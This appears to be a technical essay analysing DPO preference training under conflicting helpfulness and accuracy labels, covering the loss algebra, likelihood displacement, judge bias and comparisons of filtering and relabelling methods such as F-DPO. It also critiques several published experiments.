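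Suppose 20% of a model's answers are false and the judge misses a quarter of those, so it reports an error rate of 15%. If training on the judge's flags then removes every kind of error the judge can detect, the judge will report 0% while the true rate is 5%. Accuracy has improved, but the judge cannot detect any of the remaining errors. This could happen even if the judge's ratings correlated highly with people's on a mixture of easy and hard cases.

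The model also labelled the training data under instructions to be extremely strict, but scored answers in the evaluation under instructions not to be a harsh critic. In the evaluation, an answer counted as a hallucination only if it scored below 5 out of 10. An answer with one small error would therefore be flagged in the training data but pass the evaluation, so the share of flagged answers in the data can't be compared with the hallucination rates reported after training.

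*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that model judges favour student models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The bias is stronger for smaller students and some types of question, and is particularly hard to detect on subjective questions. Both concerns apply to the work by Chaduvula's team, because helpfulness is highly subjective and the models they trained had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. One of the team's results does not depend on the judge, because it comes from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has an answer key. Qwen2.5-14B's score on that test rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. This makes it unlikely that the whole improvement came from judge bias, though the result covers only one of the seven models.

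Scoring with a second judge can show how much of a measured gain depends on the first. In their mathematics experiments, Shen and colleagues used a Qwen model both to label solutions as engaging and to score the results, and the share of engaging solutions rose from 50% to 87%. When GPT-4o, which was not used for labelling, scored the results, the share rose from 84% to 97%. The two judges agree only on the direction of the change, since GPT-4o's gain is about a third of the size, although the paper treats the results as close agreement. GPT-4o rated more solutions as engaging from the start, which left less room for improvement. A human check on 100 problems left more room, and the gain was still smaller than the Qwen judge's, at 23 percentage points by majority vote of three annotators compared with 39.

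That check covered only engagement. For helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, the same paper relies on reward models trained on preferences for those qualities. Li and colleagues also use a reward model to score correctness on HelpSteer, with just 188 test questions. A reward model learns what answers with high correctness ratings tend to look like, without looking anything up. It also learns any preference its labellers had for length or a confident tone, and a language model trained on similar labels will have learned much the same things. A higher score therefore shows that training moved the model toward the labels, but doesn't establish that its answers are more often true. Measuring that requires an answer key, a claim-by-claim check or a person with a reference book.

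## What a single DPO run does with opposite labels

Suppose a training set contains the Canberra pair twice, once with the accuracy label and once with the helpfulness label. A single DPO run trains one set of model weights on both copies. The margin it settles at depends only on β and the share of label weight favouring each answer.

### One pair with both labels

Call "Canberra" answer A and the Sydney sentence answer B, and let $m$ be the margin of A over B. A share $p$ of the label weight favours A, and the rest favours B. The share may come from counting labels, as when three judges out of four choose A, or from weights that a developer puts on the accuracy and helpfulness losses. The loss on the pair is

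$$L(m) = -p \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = \beta\,\big(\sigma(\beta m) - p\big)$$

The slope is negative while $\sigma(\beta m)$ is below $p$ and positive once it is above, so the loss has a single lowest point, where the two are equal. Solving for the margin gives

$$\beta m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the same formula for labels that contain errors. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) gives an equivalent result. If the correct answer is certain but a share η of the labels is flipped, the model's fitted preference for that answer settles at 1 − η. Both papers study mistakes, but the same algebra applies to real disagreement, so a 3:1 split leads to the same margin whether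 one judge in four made a mistake or was judging a different quality.

With β = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Share of label weight for A | β × margin | Margin | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.673 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 11.0 | 0.562 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22.0 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46.0 | 0.056 |

With equal weights, the best margin is zero, and the loss cannot fall below 0.693, its value before training. With a 3:1 weighting, the best margin is about 11, which multiplies the odds of A against B by 3¹⁰, or roughly 59,000.

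Before training, the reference model already gave "Canberra" a log-probability 12 higher than the Sydney sentence. If the 3:1 weighting had favoured Sydney, the margin would be −11 and "Canberra" would still be slightly more probable. A margin of zero therefore keeps whatever preference the starting model had, rather than making the two answers equally likely. That preserves the correct answer here, but it would also preserve a fluent falsehood on questions where the starting model leaned towards one.

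Developers can shift the balance by weighting the labels. Qu and colleagues show that multiplying the weight of the labels for A by $g^+$ and those for B by $g^-$ adds $\log(g^+/g^-)$ to the best value of β times the margin. Suppose two helpfulness labels favour Sydney and one accuracy label favours Canberra. Giving accuracy labels four times the weight changes the ratio of Canberra to Sydney from 1:2 to 4:2, so the margin settles at 6.9 in Canberra's favour.

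The floor of 0.693 is easy to miss in a training log because conflicting pairs may have little effect on the average loss. If 8% of the pairs carry both labels with equal weight, they raise the lowest possible average by only 0.055. To see the floor, a developer has to log the loss on conflicting pairs separately.

#### Are the two losses negatives of each other?

Li and colleagues explain the harm from conflict by stating that the two losses on such a pair are opposite, $\mathcal{L}_1 = -\mathcal{L}_2$. This can't be right, because both losses are always positive. If $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the loss for the label that favours A, the actual relation is

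$$\mathcal{L}_2 - \mathcal{L}_1 = \beta m$$

The two losses in the earlier example differ by this amount, 0.3. Their gradients point in opposite directions, but under equal weights they cancel only when the margin is zero. At that example's margin of 3, the Sydney label's gradient is larger, which moves the margin back towards zero.

The error would matter to anyone choosing weights. If the losses were negatives of each other, equal weights would produce no gradient at any margin, and the slightest inequality would drive the margin up without limit. With the actual losses, a 51:49 split settles at a margin of 0.4. Li and colleagues are still right that the labels pull the model in opposing directions.

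*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a model Pareto-critical when no small change to its weights would reduce the loss on every objective. For a single pair with both labels, every margin is Pareto-critical, because any change that lowers one loss raises the other. Training can only pick a compromise, which $p$ determines.

### Opposite labels on different pairs

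We can use a toy reward to work out when one model can satisfy both of the earlier blood-pressure pairs, the helpfulness pair that rewarded detail and the accuracy pair that rewarded caution.

Suppose the reward that DPO implicitly fits, β times the change in an answer's log-probability, depends only on detail, with $a$ for a detailed answer and 0 for a brief one. The reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers is then $a$ for the helpfulness pair and $-a$ for the accuracy pair, which is equivalent to giving one pair both labels. With equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, the best value of $a$ is zero and the loss stays at 0.693. With three helpfulness pairs to every accuracy pair, $a$ settles at log 3, and the model favours detail on all questions about drugs, including those where it will get the dose wrong.

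We now add a feature called "checked claims", which is 1 if every claim in the answer would pass a check and 0 otherwise. It has its own weight, $c$.

| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Reward gap | Gap when a = 2 and c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Detailed, claims check out | Brief, claims check out | a | 2 |
| Accuracy | Brief, claims check out | Detailed, wrong dose | c − a | 2 |

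Any weights with $c > a > 0$ put both pairs in the right order. With $a = 2$ and $c = 4$, the loss on each pair is 0.127, and scaling both weights up brings it closer to zero. The model then gives a reward of 6 to a detailed, correct answer, 4 to a brief, correct one and 2 to a detailed answer with a wrong dose. Both groups of labellers presumably wanted this ranking.

When a pair carries both labels, no extra feature can bring its average loss below 0.693, because the reward gap under the helpfulness label is exactly the negative of the gap under the accuracy label. The floor is the same for a larger model, or one that knows more geography, unless something in the set-up indicates which objective applies.

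The toy reward also suggests why the model might fail to learn a rule that satisfies both pairs. Suppose the model only weakly distinguishes its sound claims from its guesses, so "checked claims" has a value of 0.1 instead of 1. At the start of training, the pulls on detail cancel, and progress depends on $c$. The pull on $c$ is a tenth as strong, and each unit of $c$ changes the reward by a tenth as much, so the accuracy pair's reward gap initially grows 100 times more slowly. A run of one to three epochs could easily end before the model learns the rule.

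Even with a clear signal, the first step under equal weighting raises only $c$, which improves the accuracy pair and leaves the helpfulness pair unchanged. Raising both $a$ and $c$, with $c$ rising twice as much, would have improved both pairs at once. Chen and colleagues point out that weighted sums in general can miss an update that helps every objective.

Real objectives may conflict less than those in the toy example, where the angle between the two gradients is 180° with detail alone and 135° with both features. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measured this angle for two DPO objectives during training. On UltraFeedback data without directly contradictory labels, the gradients for instruction-following and honesty were nearly at right angles, so a small step on one had almost no effect on the other. When the model trained on the two objectives in turn, both improved.

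#### Opposition within the helpfulness labels

A dataset with only helpfulness labels can also push accuracy in both directions. In the invented audit of 10,000 pairs, some pairs had one factual and one false answer. The helpfulness label favoured the factual answer in 2,000 of these and the false one in 800. If factuality were the only feature the model could learn, its reward would settle at log(2,000/800), or 0.92, in favour of factual answers. For medical and legal questions, the counts were 250 and 220, which gives 0.13. Adding an accuracy label to each of those 470 pairs would change the split to 720 against 220 and raise the reward to 1.19.

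*When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) describes the same balance for any score that accompanies a preference label, such as correctness or length. For small enough updates, pairs whose chosen answer has the worse score tend to make the model worse on that score, while the other pairs tend to reverse the decline. In the experiments, the decline grew steadily with exposure to conflicting pairs in the domains where those pairs dominated, and in one domain it reversed on its own.

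### Raising the conflict ratio step by step

Li and colleagues tested the effect of conflict directly by drawing equal-sized training subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The two objectives were correctness and verbosity for HelpSteer, and helpfulness and harmlessness for BeaverTails. They trained Alpaca-7B on both datasets with two methods. DPO soups trains a separate model for each objective and averages their weights. MODPO trains a model on one objective, then uses its reward differences as an offset in the DPO loss for the other. They also repeated the BeaverTails test of DPO soups on a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B.

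Every increase in conflict lowered the Pareto front, for both methods and both datasets. With DPO soups at 90% conflict, the front was close to the scores of the model before preference training. The front fell more for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. LLaMA-2-7B started from higher scores and showed the same pattern.

Removing conflict also had the drawback of narrowing the front, so changing the weights between the objectives made less difference to the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues conjecture that controlling the conflict ratio makes the data less versatile. A simpler explanation, at least for DPO soups, is that the two models' training data differ only in the labels of conflicting pairs. Without such pairs, the models train on identical data and should come out nearly the same, so averaging them in any proportion gives roughly the same model.

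The result at 90% has a similar explanation. If nine in ten labels are opposite, training moves the two models' weights in roughly opposite directions, so averaging them equally gives weights close to the starting point. This explains the middle of the front better than its ends, where each model is used alone and should still have improved on its own objective.

The sweep is good evidence that conflict reduces these methods' gains, but weaker evidence about a single pooled run. DPO soups never puts opposite labels into the same loss. MODPO comes closer, though it still trains on one objective first. Li and colleagues tested a plain weighted sum of two DPO losses in their main comparison, where MODPO generally beat it, but they left it out of the sweep. The HelpSteer subsets were also small. If all 582 conflicting pairs came from the 970 training pairs, only 388 pairs were free of conflict,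 so no subset can have been larger than that.

### A pooled run that ended below its starting point

Shen and colleagues provide the most direct test of pooling. Their baseline pools the preference pairs for every objective in one ordinary DPO run. They ran it on the full UltraFeedback data and again on 7,500 pairs where the helpfulness and honesty labels favour different answers.

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty |
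|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.555 | 0.300 |
| Pooled DPO on the full data | 0.604 | 0.306 |
| Pooled DPO on 7,500 conflicting pairs | 0.340 | 0.073 |

On the full data, pooling raised both scores slightly, although the gain in honesty is too small to distinguish from run-to-run variation. On the conflicting pairs, helpfulness fell by about 40% and honesty by about three quarters, and both falls are far too large to be run-to-run variation. Methods that kept the objectives separate trained on the same 7,500 pairs and finished above the starting model on both scores, so the pairs were still useful for training.

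According to the algebra, opposite labels in equal proportion should leave the model unchanged. An unequal split doesn't explain the fall in both helpfulness and honesty either, because it should have raised whichever quality most labels favoured and lowered the other.

The way the labels were attached to pairs is a more promising explanation. If every pair had carried both labels with equal weight, the gradients for every parameter would have cancelled exactly at the start, and the model would not have changed apart from a little noise from the order of the batches. A fall of this size suggests that the labels did not cancel pair by pair. This fits Shen and colleagues' description, in which each pair selects either the more helpful answer or the more honest one, and so pushes the model in only one direction.

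Across thousands of such pairs, the updates to general traits like detail or caution roughly cancel, while the updates specific to each pair remain. A model with 8 billion weights can lower its loss by memorizing which answer won on which prompt. Memorizing arbitrary winners teaches it nothing about helpfulness or honesty, but that alone shouldn't make its new answers much worse. They would get much worse only if the model shifted probability to answers that are worse than both of those in the pair.

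### How both answers can lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two changes in log-probability and doesn't limit either change. The earlier example would have had the same margin and loss if the log-probabilities of "Canberra" and the Sydney sentence had fallen by 4.5 and 7.5. But the probability of "Canberra" would have dropped from 13.5% to 0.15%, and the lost probability would have gone to other answers, which the loss doesn't require to be true.

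*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers during training, even as the loss falls. The paper calls the displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

Displacement is common. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, as it trained on 100 dialogue pairs. Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and that of the rejected ones from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them, which DPO is designed to widen, grew from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand epochs is extreme, but *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found the same trend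 over four epochs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where all ten chosen summaries picked at random steadily lost probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also observed the drop on test data, so it isn't limited to the answers a model trained on.

#### Why the chosen answer falls

To rule out complicated causes, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely.

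Their explanation is based on the vectors that a model uses to represent words. DPO mainly raises the probability of words whose vectors align with the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. When the chosen and rejected responses are "No" and "Never", subtracting one vector from the other largely removes their shared negative meaning. The remaining difference can point towards an unrelated word or even one with the opposite meaning.

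For longer answers, Razin and colleagues predict the fall with a similarity score. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors as it reads answer $y$, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H(y_w), H(y_l)\rangle - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

where the first term is large when the two summed vectors are long and point the same way. To test it, they ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher the group's score, the further the chosen answers fell. In the lowest-scoring groups they rose. Counting how many edits separate the two texts predicted nothing useful.

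In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. Accuracy labels will often reject the longer answer, while helpfulness labels often choose it, so displacement could lower the probability of the chosen answer more in accuracy pairs than in helpfulness pairs. Nobody seems to have tested this.

#### When displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues' safety experiment shows that displacement can defeat the purpose of training. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT to refuse unsafe requests, with no competing objective. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. As training reduced the probability of the dispreferred refusal, the probability of the preferred one also fell, and compliant answers became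 more likely.

Factual questions carry a similar risk because they have few correct answers and many wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this argument about mathematics, where several earlier studies found that DPO tends to lower performance. When a correct answer loses probability, that probability may well go to an incorrect one. A request for dinner ideas has many good answers, so the same loss would probably do little harm.

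The lost probability may also go to text that is neither helpful nor accurate. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) trained Pythia-410M, another small model, and found that both answers in the pair became less likely while probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident about, an effect known as squeezing. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) credits the idea to Ren and Sutherland, who traced the effect to the training pressure that lowers the probability of rejected answers. This pressure dominates the gradient and moves probability to the most likely token at each position.

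Developers often add a term that rewards the model for reproducing the chosen answer. In the runs described in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, which included such a term, the implicit reward of the rejected answers fell to −14.2 while that of the chosen answers stayed within 0.08 of zero. The paper did not test whether the chosen answers' reward would have fallen without the term. A similar term doesn't always prevent a decline, since *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) found that the chosen answers still lost probability under CPO, a method that includes one. With opposite labels, the term might keep the text fluent, but it can't resolve the conflict because it would support both "Canberra" and the Sydney sentence, each of which is the chosen answer under one of the labels.

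### Does displacement explain the pooled result?

This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, because Shen and colleagues do not report the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers or show what the collapsed model wrote.

The best theoretical support comes from Razin and colleagues' analysis of training on many pairs, which shows that the probability of a chosen answer falls further when the same answer is rejected elsewhere in the data. The analysis covers exact repeats, which may be rare in Shen and colleagues' data, but there an honest style of answer is repeatedly chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. If the result extends to answers that are merely similar, pooling conflicting pairs would make displacement worse.

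Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels also suggest that wrong labels harm real runs more than the formula predicts. *ROPO* (2024) altered 20% of the labels at random, and DPO's win rate against reference answers fell by as much as 14.4%. If those labels were flipped, the resulting 80:20 split should still give a margin of about 14 in the right direction at β = 0.1. *Triple Preference Optimization* swapped the chosen and rejected answers in half of a 40,000-pair UltraFeedback set, and then in all of it. With half swapped, each pair has only one label but the set as a whole has no consistent direction, much like Shen and colleagues' 7,500 pairs.

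DPO's scores fell as the share of swapped labels rose. With every label swapped, they reached zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests. A score of zero looks more like a general breakdown in the model's output, which displacement could cause, than a learned preference for the worse of two answers. A model with only that preference should still solve some school mathematics problems.

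Some evidence also suggests that displacement doesn't fully explain the collapse. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction-following, so displacement there may usually be benign. One of the methods that did well on the 7,500 conflicting pairs used ordinary DPO to train a separate model for each objective, and displacement should have affected those runs too. If displacement caused the collapse, mixing the labels must have made it much worse.

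For this part of the study, Shen and colleagues describe one epoch of training with a batch size of 120 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. With those settings, 7,500 pairs would give about 63 updates, compared with roughly 1,400 for the full data. It would be surprising if 63 very small updates did so much damage when 1,400 barely changed the scores. The conflict run may have used different settings, but Shen and colleagues do not report them separately.

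Several other details are missing or ambiguous:

- The paper doesn't say how many of the 7,500 pairs selected the more helpful answer and how many the more honest one.
- It gives β as 0.1 for the mathematics and tutoring experiments but gives no value for this one.
- It names the model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one place and Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no chat training, in another.
- Both scores come from reward models, which may score badly broken text in unpredictable ways, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

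The result is a serious warning about pooling, but it comes from one experiment and its cause is unknown. It doesn't establish that training on a dataset with a conflict ratio of 8% or 24% will make a model worse. In the full UltraFeedback data, where the two labels disagreed on 24.2% of samples, the pooled run did not measurably lower either score.

A developer can look for the cause in any new run by recording the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately, for conflicting pairs only:

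| Loss on conflicting pairs | Log-probabilities | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays near 0.693 | Both level | The labels cancel, and the model keeps its original preference |
| Stays near 0.693 | Both falling together | The margin is stuck at zero while other answers gain |
| Falls | Chosen level or rising, rejected falling | The model has found a feature that fits both sets of labels, or has memorized the pairs |
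| Falls | Both falling | Likelihood displacement |

If the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers are falling, the developer should sample new answers from the model and read them, since these log-probabilities don't measure the quality of the answers that became more likely. If the loss falls on the training pairs but stays near 0.693 on held-out conflicting pairs, the model has probably memorized the labels.

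## Filtering, relabelling and replacing conflicting pairs

A developer who has found the conflicting pairs in a dataset can drop them, relabel them or replace the answers. Dropping them takes no work beyond the audit that found them. Relabelling takes only a few more lines of code, but it relies more on the factuality flags, because a wrong flag reverses a good label instead of discarding it. Replacing the answers requires generating and scoring new text.

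Take the invented audit of 10,000 pairs again, and assume that every flag is correct. Assume also that each replacement answer is factual and better than both originals, and that the developer pairs it with each of them. The choices then have these effects:

| Choice | Pairs to train on | Pairs that favour a factual answer over a false one | Pairs that favour a false answer over a factual one |
|---|---|---|---|
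| Keep the conflicting pairs | 10,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Drop them | 9,200 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Relabel them | 10,000 | 2,800 | 0 |
| Replace one answer | 10,800 | 2,800 | 0 |

### Dropping conflicting pairs

Dropping the 800 pairs avoids training the model to prefer false answers to factual ones, but it also removes the only pairs in which accuracy and helpfulness conflict. In each of the 2,000 remaining pairs with one false answer, the factual answer is also the more helpful one. A model could rank the answers in all of these pairs correctly by learning what sounds helpful, and it might still prefer Sydney to Canberra as Australia's capital.

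Filtering also shrinks the dataset unevenly. It removes 22% of the medical and legal pairs, where accuracy matters most, but only 2% of the creative ones.

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, measured the downside of filtering when the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a Llama-3 model with DPO to be harmless, then trained it on helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback. One run used all the pairs, another only the conflicting ones, and a third only those in which the chosen answer was better on both objectives. The harmless rate comes from a test of harmful requests. The helpful win rate compares the model with the original model before any preference training, so 50% means no change.

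| Helpfulness pairs used | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Conflicting only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Agreeing only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on only the agreeing pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only about a fifth of the gain in helpfulness. Some of the shortfall may come from training on fewer pairs. The loss of helpfulness would probably be smaller if the other objective were accuracy instead of harmlessness, because a true answer is often useful too, whereas a refusal is often safe but useless.

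#### Keeping the pairs with the most agreement

A stricter filter ranks every pair by how far the objectives agree and keeps only the top of the list. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single*, tested this on UltraFeedback. They labelled each pair by just one of its four ratings and adjusted the choice of rating so that 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels contradicted the overall preference. They then ranked the pairs by the conflict score described earlier, which small reward models estimate. After training Llama-3.1-8B on different selections, the team measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

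| Training data | 10% of labels in conflict | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| All pairs | 21.1 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| Random 30% of pairs | 19.6 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Most conflicting 30% | 12.3 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Most agreeing 30% | 26.1 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
| All pairs, relabelled by the mean of the four ratings | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

At the highest level of conflict, training on a random 30% of the pairs gave better results than training on all of them. Training on the most conflicting pairs made the model worse than it was before preference training, but the drop was much smaller than in Shen and colleagues' pooled run.

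Training on the 30% of pairs that agree most even beat training on the full set with better labels. This doesn't show that dropping conflicting pairs is better than relabelling them, because the selection also discards near-ties, whose labels carry little information. When only 10% of labels conflict, removing every conflict would still leave 90% of the pairs. A fairer test would make the same selection from the relabelled pairs.

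The tests also measured only general quality, as judged by other models. They did not score truthfulness separately, so they can't show whether the model learned to prefer true answers or just answers that looked good on every scale.

Selecting pairs takes some computing time when the dataset lacks separate labels. Training on all the pairs took 33.6 GPU-hours, while training on the selected 30% took 18.6, including about 8.5 for the reward models and scoring. The reward models also need their correction for length. When Zhang and colleagues left it out, the final model's answers were 11% longer at the highest level of conflict, and its win rate fell from 24.7 to 22.1.

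Developers can also keep every pair and turn down the weight of those in conflict. For two objectives, the loss that Zhang and colleagues derive for this is

$$-\log \sigma(2\beta m - g)$$

where $g$ is how far the other objective's reward model puts the chosen answer ahead of the rejected one. If the other objective disagrees, $g$ is negative and the pair has less influence. At the start of training, a pair with $g = 2$ has a gradient weight of 0.88, and one with $g = -2$ has a weight of 0.12. This method scored between 21.0 and 24.7, better than ordinary DPO on all the pairs but worse than the selected subset at every level of conflict. It also took 42.4 GPU-hours.

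#### When too few pairs remain

There is no fixed minimum number of training pairs. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pairs they kept from 10% to 50% and found that the smallest subsets undertrained the model, while increasing the share eventually stopped helping. Chaduvula and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on parts of their relabelled dataset. Its hallucination rate fell from 5.0% with 11,250 pairs to 1.2% with 22,500, and doubling the data again made no difference.

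Many datasets would fall well short of that after filtering. Filtering would probably have left Li and colleagues with 388 HelpSteer pairs and less than half of BeaverTails. They conclude that conflicting pairs are too common to throw away, which seems right for those two datasets but less so for a large one with a conflict ratio of 8%.

A developer can check whether the filtered set is too small by training on a random subset of the same size. If that model does about as well as one trained on the full set, size isn't the problem. In the UltraFeedback data with 10% conflict, the model trained on a random 30% scored 1.6 points lower than the one trained on the full set. The number of accuracy pairs left for each type of prompt also matters. The invented audit leaves 720 for mathematics and code but only 250 for medicine and law.

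### Relabelling by accuracy

Chaduvula and colleagues call their relabelling method F-DPO, short for factuality-aware DPO. It swaps the chosen and rejected answers whenever the chosen one is false and the rejected one is factual. During training, it then subtracts a fixed penalty, λ, from the margin of every pair that differs in accuracy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

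Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the factuality flags of the chosen and rejected answers. After the swap, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is false and 0 if the flags are equal. Pairs with equal flags keep the ordinary DPO loss, even when both answers are false.

#### One pair, step by step

Suppose the helpfulness judge chose the Sydney sentence. Its flag is 1 and the flag for "Canberra" is 0, so $\Delta h$ is −1 and F-DPO swaps the two answers. Now "Canberra" is the chosen answer and $\Delta h$ is 1.

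In the earlier example, the margin of "Canberra" over "Sydney" was 3 partway through training with β = 0.1. With the swapped label, ordinary DPO would give this pair a loss of 0.554 and a gradient weight of 0.43. Setting λ = 100, the value used for the main results, reduces the effective margin to 3 − 100 = −97. The loss rises to 9.7 and the weight to 0.9999, so the pair has 2.3 times as much influence on the next step.

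The larger effect comes later, because the weight hardly falls as the model improves:

| Margin in favour of the factual answer | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

Ordinary DPO largely stops widening the margin on a pair once the model has clearly learned it. F-DPO keeps widening it at almost full strength until it nears 100, when the odds of the factual answer against the false one have grown by a factor of about 10⁴³. The log-probability of "Canberra" started at −2 and can't exceed 0, so at least 98 of those 100 points would have to come from making the Sydney sentence less likely. Few runs will get that far, but the constant downward pressure on rejected answers raises the risk of likelihood displacement.

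These numbers depend on β, which the appendix doesn't give, although it lists three epochs, a learning rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and values of λ from 0 to 100. The team used a training library whose default β is 0.1. The starting weight depends on β times λ, which is 10 when β = 0.1 and λ = 100. With β = 0.01, the product would be only 1 and the starting weight would be 0.73. Anyone who copies λ = 100 without knowing β may therefore be running a much stronger or weaker version of the method.

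At β = 0.1, the formula also predicts little benefit from a very large penalty. The starting weight is 0.73 for λ = 10, 0.88 for λ = 20 and 0.99 for λ = 50, so raising λ from 50 to 100 mostly makes the weight fall later. Chaduvula and colleagues report diminishing returns only above λ = 100, but the largest value they list is 100.

The penalty also changes the balance of the whole dataset. Of the 45,000 training pairs, 20,000 have a factual chosen answer and a false rejected one. If every pair's gradient is about the same size apart from the penalty, these pairs contribute 44% of the total gradient magnitude in ordinary DPO. With λ = 100 and β = 0.1, they contribute 62% at the start of training and 87% once every pair has reached a margin of 20. The helpfulness labels on the other pairs therefore have less influence as training goes on.

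#### Results on seven models

The 45,000 pairs come from Skywork Reward-Preference, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs with human and model labels. For the synthetic errors, a language model rewrote correct answers with two or three subtle mistakes while keeping them fluent and confident. The team trained seven open models with ordinary DPO and with F-DPO, with these results:

| Model | Hallucination rate before training | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
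|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less accurate. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, and the gap was nearly the same in three repeated runs on Llama-3.2-1B. On TruthfulQA, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice score by 8.5 points, while ordinary DPO lowered it by 2.8.

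Only Gemma-2-2B had a higher hallucination rate after F-DPO than before any preference training. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 answers. If so, Gemma-2-2B went from 49 bad answers to 58, which could be chance, and Gemma-2-9B improved by just two answers. F-DPO clearly repaired most of the damage from ordinary DPO in these two models, but whether it made either more accurate than before preference training isn't clear.

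F-DPO mostly preserved helpfulness, which rose for all seven models on held-out prompts from the same dataset. On AlpacaEval, however, Qwen3-8B scored 8.00 out of 10 after F-DPO, compared with 8.21 after ordinary DPO, and its share of inadequate answers doubled from 3% to 6%. Its hallucination rate on AlpacaEval also went up, so the model seems to have become slightly less helpful and less accurate outside its training data. This doesn't fit well with Chaduvula and colleagues' interpretation that there was a trade-off in which training suppressed well-written but doubtful answers.

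#### Is it the swap or the penalty?

To separate the two parts of the method, the team tested each one alone. These are the hallucination rates for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Labels | No penalty | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Swapped | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Chaduvula and colleagues describe the penalty as the main source of improvement, but on this model the swap alone did almost as well. The gap between 3.6% and 3.2% is probably a difference of two answers. On Gemma-2-9B, the swap without the penalty gave 6.4%, slightly better than the full method.

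The formula may explain why the penalty works without the swap. A conflicting pair with its original label has $\Delta h = -1$, so subtracting $\lambda\,\Delta h$ adds 100 to its margin. The loss then treats the pair as already learned, and its starting weight at β = 0.1 is 0.00005. If the team applied the formula as written, the penalty alone effectively drops the conflicting pairs and emphasizes the pairs that already favour the factual answer.

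That makes this a useful comparison of dropping with relabelling. With the penalty in place, dropping gives 3.2% and relabelling gives 0.8%, a difference of about 12 answers in 500. The difference is probably more than chance, and it fits the idea that a model can't learn from a filtered dataset to choose a dull true answer over an attractive false one. This is only one comparison on one model, though the team found that the swap also gave some improvement on three others.

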